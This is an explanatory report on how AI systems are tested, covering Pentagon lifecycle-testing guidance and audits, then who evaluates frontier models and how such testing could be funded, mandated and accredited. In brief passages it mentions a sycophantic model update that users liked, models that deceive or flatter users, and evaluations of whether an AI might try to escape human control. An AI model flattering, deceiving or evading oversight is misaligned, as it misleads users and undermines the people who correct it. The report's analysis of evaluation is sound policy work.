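The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has documented its attempt at lifecycle testing better than almost anyone else. Its guidance covers testing from early research to the years after a system enters service, but government auditors found that most of it had not been put into practice.

### Developmental tests, then operational tests

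The Pentagon has traditionally tested weapons in a fixed order, starting with tests by the contractor. Developmental testing then checks the design against its written requirements and gives the engineers feedback. Finally, in operational testing, government testers judge whether the system works well enough in realistic conditions to go into full production. According to GAO, they have usually tested items from the first small production run.

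This order suits a truck, because testers need a built truck to drive and the trucks built later will be close copies of it. A separate final test also guards against wishful thinking. The office that oversees operational testing was set up in 1983, after problems with the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Bradley's test programme was not fully worked out until late in the vehicle's development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

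The drawback is that testers discover some faults very late. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023) points out that programmes rarely set aside time or money for serious problems found just before fielding, so they often deliver a less capable system to stay on schedule. Major programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable systems, up from about 10 in 2019. GAO thinks many programmes start with unrealistic plans, which the tests then expose, and it doesn't put most of the blame on testers.

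This order suits AI less well because developers may keep retraining a model after troops start using it, leaving no final version to test. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that AI has no clear boundary between developmental and operational testing.

### Testing as a continuum

Collins and Senechal, both defence test officials, proposed that testing run alongside design from the start and continue in the field. The Pentagon's developmental test office calls its version "developmental Test and Evaluation as a Continuum" and bases it on three tenets.

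One tenet is a "campaign of learning" tied to what troops need. Under the older sequence, early testers might check that a drone's camera can make out a one-metre object from three kilometres away, and only the operational testers would check whether a patrol using the drone finds more enemy trucks. Under the continuum, testers check from the beginning whether the drone helps the patrol find trucks, and they continue after the drone is in service.

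Another tenet is timely support for decisions. Planners fill in a table called the Integrated Decision Support Key, which lists each decision, the information it requires and the test that will supply it. For example, a commander who has to decide whether to use the drone at night needs to know how many trucks it misses in the dark. The Department of Defense also wants planners to mark whether each test happens once, repeatedly or almost continuously. The table should help a short-staffed test team, because it shows which tests will keep taking up their time and which don't inform any decision.

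The remaining tenet is that testers should share the engineers' digital tools, including digital twins, which are detailed computer models of physical systems. The Army's test command already simulates its vehicle ranges, so it can run many more trials than on a real range and test in weather that doesn't occur on the day. But the guidebook warns that simulations aren't yet ready for realistic mission tests of AI. Testers will probably have to approve a simulation again for AI even if they have already approved it for ordinary weapons, which takes more of their time.

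The table compares what a test team does under the two approaches.

| Stage | Older sequence | Continuum |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Mostly waits for a design | Checks the data with future users, tries prototype models, tells designers what the system must record |
| Detailed design | Checks written requirements | Tests the model, then the whole system, and repeats this after retraining |
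| Before full production | Runs a separate operational test | Runs an operational test that builds on earlier results |
| After fielding | Often shrinks or disbands | Watches for drift, retests updates, helps renew safety approvals |

The continuum therefore adds work at both ends of the lifecycle. In the middle, testers following the guidebook should try more conditions, spaced more closely, than standard test design requires, because an AI system's behaviour can change abruptly between similar situations.

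### An image recogniser on a drone

In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four frameworks for planning AI tests. They cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it and its performance on missions. For example, the Army could use them to plan tests of drone software that finds enemy trucks in video. CDAO (2024) described them as a first step towards more detailed guidebooks.

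The model framework starts with the data. Testers check the labels, keep some images out of training and record where everything came from. They then choose a measure of success. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images contain a truck. The software finds 90 of those trucks and raises false alarms on 30 of the other 900 images. It is right about 960 images, so its accuracy is 96%. Software that never reported a truck would still be 90% accurate, so two other measures are more useful. Recall, the share of trucks the software finds, is 90%, and precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

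Testers can also check the model on images that nobody has labelled. In metamorphic testing, they change an image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the model's output. If the model finds a truck in one frame but not in a slightly darker copy, one of the two results is wrong.

Next, under the systems integration framework, engineers add the software to the drone in small steps and test after each one. The drone's vibration may blur the video, or its small processor may skip frames. The Department of Defense notes that a dirty camera lens, for example, can make a fielded model less effective. Testers also check whether the drone stays reliable, works with other equipment and resists hacking. If the model needs retraining, they have to test it again afterwards.

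The human-systems framework covers 13 topics, including workload, training and whether operators know the software's limits. One of the most important is calibrated trust, which means that operators rely on the software about as much as its performance justifies. If only 75% of its alarms are correct and a tired operator accepts nearly all of them, the operator trusts it too much. CDAO wants testers to assess training with typical soldiers, not engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews. CDAO also says there are no ready-made measures for two of the topics, explanations of the AI's decisions and unexpected behaviour that emerges in use.

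Finally, the operational framework tests the whole system in a realistic mission, where trucks will be much rarer than in the test images. If only one image in 100 contains a truck, 10,000 images will include 100 trucks. The software will still find 90 of them, but at the same false alarm rate it will also raise about 330 false alarms. Its accuracy is still about 97%, but its precision has fallen from 75% to 21%. An operator who learned to expect three alarms out of four to be correct will now find that most are false. The enemy may also hide the trucks under nets, which could lower recall.

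CDAO recommends testing under realistic conditions from early development onwards, followed by a limited release to some units and continued monitoring. The frameworks explain what to test, but according to the guidebook's summary, AI systems need more test resources than traditional ones, and many programmes lack the time, money or staff. CDAO suggests automated testing as one way to ease the shortage.

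### Shared test software

To support that automation, CDAO has funded the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, a set of software tools for testing AI models. *CDAO JATIC*, a page by the software company Kitware, explains that JATIC was needed because military programmes were building their own test tools, with little guarantee that the tools were mature or would work together. With shared tools, the drone team could reuse a program that adds fog to images instead of writing its own.

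The first prototypes were for software that classifies images or finds objects in them, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*. They suit the drone, but a tool that adds fog to pictures doesn't help test a language model that plans supply routes. JATIC also focuses on models, so it does little for tests of operators and missions, which take up much more of people's time. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) still listed basic questions about systems already in the field, such as how to equip them for continuous monitoring and when someone should intervene.

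### What reviewers advised

The National Academies reviewed AI testing in the Air Force and Space Force in 2023, before the frameworks existed. They found that testing relied largely on improvised processes, with no force-wide group of AI experts and no common policy. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the National Academies thought this officer lacked the authority to make changes across the service. They recommended that the Secretary of the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian as a "champion" for AI testing. They also called for lasting funding, a trained workforce and an immediate review of what AI testing would require.

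*Safe and Effective* (2025), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that the armed services place operators with developers early on. It also recommended that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that programmes don't each build their own. Contracts, it said, should require companies to identify which parts of a system use AI in ways that raise new concerns, because testers might otherwise overlook "hidden AI".

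CNAS argues for involving operators early, partly because late design changes cost more, but the evidence for that cost difference is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. An experiment with AI that flew combat aircraft provides a better reason. Citing a CNAS report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recounts that test pilots could override the AI and often did so too soon because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Pilots who had worked with the developers might have exposed this problem earlier, and the developers could then have changed the tactics or explained them better.

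The Federation of American Scientists' memo is mainly about benchmarks. In February 2024 the Pentagon began a pilot with the company Scale AI to develop tests of AI models for military use. The memo proposes making such tests a standard part of buying AI, repeating them after deployment and keeping the results in a central repository. It would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, partly to recruit staff who could design tests without relying on vendors. The Federation acknowledges that there is no agreement on how often to repeat the tests, which affects the cost because monthly tests would take about three times as much work as quarterly ones.

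### How much the Pentagon has adopted

In December 2025 GAO reported that the department had neither written the continuum into policy nor adopted it in practice across its programmes. Policies for software programmes and urgent purchases included parts of the approach, such as repeated testing, but policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO also found no evidence that the eight weapon programmes it examined had put these practices into effect. Programmes can generally ignore the guidebook and CDAO's frameworks because they are guidance.

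GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help shape how a programme buys its system and that users give feedback throughout testing. All 13 were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon planned to rewrite its main test policies by the end of 2026 and its acquisition policies by January 2028. The Navy rejected the recommendation to require a process for continuing user feedback. GAO notes that the Navy instead planned to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to join their test planning groups.

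CNAS's call for information sharing in contracts matches the Pentagon's guidebook, which came out a month earlier. Its proposal for common simulation tools resembles a promise in the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, to expand simulation and let joint test teams share data and tools across the department. The strategy promises investment but doesn't itself provide tools that testers can use.

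The AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 also comes close to some of the advice without quite following it. It told each service chief to appoint an AI integration lead within 30 days (Department of War, 2026). The role resembles the National Academies' champion, but the lead's job is to develop AI together with new ways of fighting, not to improve testing. The strategy also calls for benchmarks as a main criterion for buying models, as the Federation wanted, but to measure "model objectivity", not safety. The public memo doesn't require anyone to repeat safety benchmarks once a model is in use.

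### Fewer overseers, more testers?

By then the Pentagon had also cut its independent test office, which lost half its civilian positions between May 2025 and January 2026. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require, and argued that this work made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly.

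According to the acquisition strategy, the Department of War wants fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who test weapons. The central office would concentrate on the most critical programmes, and the armed services would oversee most of the others. The strategy also promises better test ranges and more automation, and would let established companies certify more of their own work.

This is a reasonable way to use scarce people if several offices are checking the same thing. An engineer who spends a month preparing briefings for overseers could have spent it testing the drone. But the cuts have already happened, and the strategy's passage on test oversight sets no target for how many testers to add. Self-certification also saves government testers' time, but it relies on companies to certify products they want to sell.

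Critics worry about losing an independent evaluator. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press and Congress pay attention to the office's annual report, which makes everyone more accountable. He said the office's expert contractors are "people you can't just grab off the street", and the magazine adds that demand for such experts will grow as weapons use more AI. GAO's 2026 review supports part of this case, finding that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

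The gap may be largest for systems that the Pentagon buys quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. The law requires the office to approve operational test plans for major programmes, but GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require it to oversee fast-track ones too. If the Army bought its drone on that route, the office might not examine it. GAO (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the office was analysing its workforce and workload after questions from Congress.

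### Thirty days to field a new model

The January strategy directs CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the military can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. It would be a big change. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

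Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that troops shouldn't have to work with models that are months or years old. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, which could mean how well a model follows its developers' intentions or how well different offices agree. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had never used AI to its full potential (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

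During a delay, an old model may make mistakes that a newer one would avoid, and 18 months is far longer than most tests take. But a newer model isn't always safer, as OpenAI found with the version of Astra it decided not to release.

Thirty days is also very little time for testing. In the tiered scheme that Britain's AI Security Institute described, the light and standard tests could take almost the whole month, before anyone had installed the model on classified networks or tried it with troops. Full expert red teaming would have to continue after the model was in use. The deadline would apply to a commercial language model that summarised the drone's reports, but it might not apply to the drone's recogniser, because a contractor would probably build that specially for the Army.

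The strategy also treats some test rules as obstacles. Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" in areas that include data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the blockers include test rules, though he could also mean obstacles to testers. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. The continuum would be easy to set aside, since it wasn't in policy in December 2025.

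Testers may also have fewer standards to test against. The guidebook calls for them to check compliance with the Pentagon's responsible AI policies. The new strategy orders CDAO to align existing AI guidance with it and requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". Defense One (2026) interprets this as replacing a higher standard for AI with the ordinary legal standard for the use of force.

The strategy does share the continuum's idea of continuing to learn from systems in the field. It calls for giving operators AI, getting their feedback within days and updating quickly, which could reveal problems that no laboratory test would find. But operators in combat can't easily tell how many trucks the drone missed. Future funding under the strategy will also depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects missions. Usage is a poor sign of safety, as OpenAI learned when users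 liked its sycophantic update.

The 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public, so the military could gain time by testing it earlier. Its testers could write their missions and scoring guides in advance, and the Pentagon could make access to unreleased versions a condition of its contracts. The Department of War already plans to choose suppliers partly by how fast they deliver new models, but it doesn't ask them in its public strategy to give testers access before release.

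## Who should test the most capable models, and who should pay?

The Pentagon can make early access a condition of sale because it is a large customer. Most people who test advanced models on the public's behalf have no such leverage. They can work for the developer, ask its permission or wait until the model is on sale. Their choice affects what they see, what they can publish and who pays them.

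### Four kinds of tester

A developer's own staff can test a model during training, look up what data it learned from and ask for a run to stop. OpenAI's staff found the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. But their employer wants to sell the model, and the public usually has to rely on the company to report what its staff find.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but for another organisation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture will provide another team, led by its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk directly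 to employees.

Government institutes such as Britain's AISI often get an unreleased model but little information about its training. They can use secret information about weapons and hacking that most private testers can't see. Independent firms and nonprofits can test a released model without asking anyone, as Gray Swan does for its public tracker. Some also test models before release, by agreement with the developer. METR's *Updates*, for example, lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

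| | Access | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff (OpenAI) | Nearly everything, from the first training run | Low | Know the model best, but may share the engineers' assumptions | Can start at once | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators (METR at Anthropic) | Much of what employees see, while the developer allows it | Separate employer, but the developer controls access | Have to learn the company's methods first | Weeks or months for a deep assessment | Donors for METR, Anthropic and Accenture for Accenture's team |
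| Government institute (AISI) | Early models by agreement, little about training | No need for company money, but ministers set the budget | Strong on national security | Days to weeks | Taxpayers |
| Outside firm or nonprofit (Gray Swan) | Released models, sometimes earlier ones | High for released models, unless it also sells to developers | Varies | Usually starts at release | Customers or donors |

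A government institute with secret expertise may never see the training run, and an embedded team that sees it may be unable to publish what it learned. This is a reason to have more than one kind of tester examine the same model, if there are enough testers.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

The best evidence on embedded evaluation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. If each model helps build the next one faster, testers have less time between models.

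Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly six person-months. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

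METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The same analysis with models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

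Outsiders would have found this harder to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could have interpreted the results as a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that reading much less plausible.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less certain. In it, Anthropic estimated a speed-up factor just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

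METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's work influenced the decision.

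Readers can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is a good reason to withhold it, since a public guide to faster training would worsen the problem METR was studying. But a company could use the same right to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers would struggle to tell which reason applied. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

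Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

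Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, predicted some of these problems in September. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. The comparison with banks is weak on authority, because a bank can't cancel part of an inspection. But Gyges goes too far in calling METR incapable of being a meaningful check, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold in the company's policy, using data that no outsider had.

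An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the newer arrangement but can still require some redactions. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more, including more of what the company wants to keep secret.

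One remedy would be to let a second group read the full version and report whether it reached the same conclusion. A government institute could do this without publishing any secrets. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic. But each extra reader gives thieves another target. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

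### When the rules require testing

In the United States, companies decide whether to let the federal government test a model before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs security agencies to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and use them to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

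Thirty days include about 21 working days, so a team of six would have about 126 tester-days, half of what a full manual test took in the earlier example of 12 testers. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, that the definition may cover too few models and that the review may be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets. It focuses on hacking, so testers who followed it closely could miss a model that deceives or flatters its users.

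California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments publicly and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to let outsiders test anything. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which partly addresses harm before release.

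The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Those who sign its safety chapter agree to run quick tests at set points during development, carry out a full assessment before release and monitor the model afterwards.

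| | Development and internal use | Before or at release | After release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Up to 30 days for hacking tests | Nothing | Government, if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, summaries of internal risks | Published summary of risk assessments | Reports of critical incidents | Developer, with outsiders optional |
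| EU code | Quick tests at set points | Full assessment | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Developer and usually outside evaluators |

The EU code comes closest to lifecycle testing, but it lets developers go without outside evaluators if they searched early and failed to find qualified ones, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The first exception keeps a shortage of testers from blocking releases, but it also means that outside testing may not happen when testers are busiest.

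### How independent is the government's own tester?

CAISI, the US testing centre, relies on companies for cooperation but not for funding. Its parent agency, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover all the leading developers or require NIST to tell the public about its tests. The service also doesn't list NIST among the agencies responsible for the classified benchmarks.

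The centre also depends on the White House and the Commerce Department. A director who can lose the job within days may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result, though the centre's rapid changes of leadership don't prove political interference. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI offers some protection, because a foreign partner would notice if CAISI softened a finding. That protection is weaker when both governments want the same result, such as a finding that a Chinese model is behind.

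The classified benchmarks raise a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

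That would make the assessments more credible, and sooner than building a new institute would. But the centres' experts already have other work, and an extra step would use up part of the 30 days.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

An evaluator hired by an AI company may lose the contract if it finds too many problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to stand between companies and evaluators. It would accredit evaluators against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an evaluator to each. The memo compares this to financial auditing, where an independent board oversees the firms that check public companies' accounts.

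AI companies, or firms they select, still do much of the deeper safety testing. The memo exaggerates in saying that AI safety claims rely entirely on such tests, since AISI and CAISSI tested Kimi K3 and Gray Swan chooses its own models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, though the team doing this work might.

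METR avoids the problem by relying mostly on donations, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It also receives money from AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, almost nine times its operating budget for 2025. Donors can be quick and generous, but they can also lose interest, and few organisations could raise that much.

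Fees could easily cover the work. If five developers each had six embedded evaluators, at $500,000 a year per evaluator including overheads, the total would be $15 million a year. Anthropic's planned investment alone averages at least $200 million a year. The harder problem is that the fees are optional, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers or insurers insist on an accredited evaluation.

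Accreditation also needs agreement on what a competent evaluation looks like. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

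Her objection is strong for broad verdicts such as "this model is safe". But evaluators can already check narrower claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or kept its monitoring on. Early accreditation could cover those checks, along with security and conflicts of interest, without fixing the methods for judging dangerous behaviour. If the clearinghouse fixed those methods too early, evaluators might keep using a poor test because the rules required it.

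The clearinghouse would also need enough evaluators to choose from. If only two firms could examine a training run and one had just worked for the developer, the clearinghouse would have no real choice. Because it would be a federal body, officials could also put pressure on it through accreditation. The memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

### Would mandatory audits create a queue?

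Mandatory testing would end the dependence on goodwill. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of some AI models before deployment. But a law can create demand for audits much faster than anyone can train auditors.

The 12 testers in the earlier example had 2,640 working days a year, while full manual tests of 20 versions would take 5,000. If the law required all 20 tests, the team would finish ten or eleven in the first year and have almost eleven months of work left, so a model completed at the end of that year might be out of date before anyone tested it.

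Lawmakers could prevent the queue by setting a deadline, but the team could then again give each version only about half a full test. The law would still produce 20 certificates, and customers might trust them more than they should. If a certificate based on a shallow check persuaded a hospital to skip its own tests, it could be worse than no certificate.

A better law might require developers to give accredited evaluators access to any model above a certain level of capability, and let the evaluators decide how deeply to test each one. If evaluators ran full tests on ten of 20 versions and chose some of the ten at random, developers couldn't safely assume that a particular version would escape full testing. Developers also couldn't drop part of an investigation midway. The government would need to protect trade secrets and limit how many evaluators could demand access at once.

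### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation for the companies building the most capable models. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models with little human involvement. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

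The proposed wait would give testers more time than the executive order does. Sixty days include about 43 working days, so six evaluators would have about 258 tester-days, just enough for one full manual test of the kind in the example. The wait would also be useful because it would come before the model influences its successor. But if three companies finished models in the same month, testing them all would require 18 evaluators at once.

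According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates, but it can also mean that an industry leader writes rules its rivals can't afford to follow. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises a suspicion of the second kind about the big AI companies' requests for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a related point about Amodei's September essay, noting that the company asking to slow the race was also winning it.

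The charge has some merit. At $2,000 per tester-day, a full test of 250 days would cost $500,000, which is trivial for Anthropic but a serious expense for a start-up with ten employees. A size threshold like California's would mostly solve this problem. Control over the standards is a bigger concern. If evaluators learn their methods at Anthropic and those methods become the national standard, every other company will have to meet a standard that suits Anthropic. Neutral funding and a choice of evaluators would reduce this risk, so the charge is a better argument for a clearinghouse than for having no outside tests.

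In September, Sacks said that it was up to developers to make their technology safe and that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Developers have the best access and the most staff, but leaving the tests entirely to them would give the largest companies even more control over what the public learns.

### How to get more testing

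Training new testers reduces capacity at first. If each of the 12 testers spends a quarter of the year training one newcomer, the team's capacity falls from 2,640 days to 1,980. In the second year, 24 trained testers have 5,280 days, enough for all 20 full tests. But if a third of them leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, the remaining 16 have time for only 14 tests. A mandate should therefore start at least a year after funding for training begins, and the funding should also cover salaries high enough to keep testers.

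Testers have to do some of their training inside companies, because that is where they can learn how developers build the most capable models. Embedded posts could provide this training if governments and smaller nonprofits could send staff to them for a few months. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

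Shared open-source tools let those people spend less time on programming. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and METR uses the related program Scout to search transcripts. A small team that starts with these tools doesn't have to build its own way of running agents and recording what they do. But if a shared program had a fault, such as stopping agents too early, several institutes could all conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. They should therefore repeat some important results with different software.

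Joint testing can save more expert time. If ten governments each ran a standard test that takes 60 tester-days, they would use 600 tester-days in total. If one government ran the test and another repeated a third of it as a check, they would use 80, leaving 520 for other models. They could also divide the work by language, since the Singapore exercises showed that an English-speaking team can badly misjudge a model's safety elsewhere.

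For this to work, governments have to trust each other's results and be able to share them. The classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 make that harder, because most other countries won't see the questions. A company may also have agreed to give an unreleased model to one government only. AISI and CAISSI could test Kimi K3 together partly because Moonshot had already released it. To test an unreleased American model together, they would need the developer's permission to share what they found.
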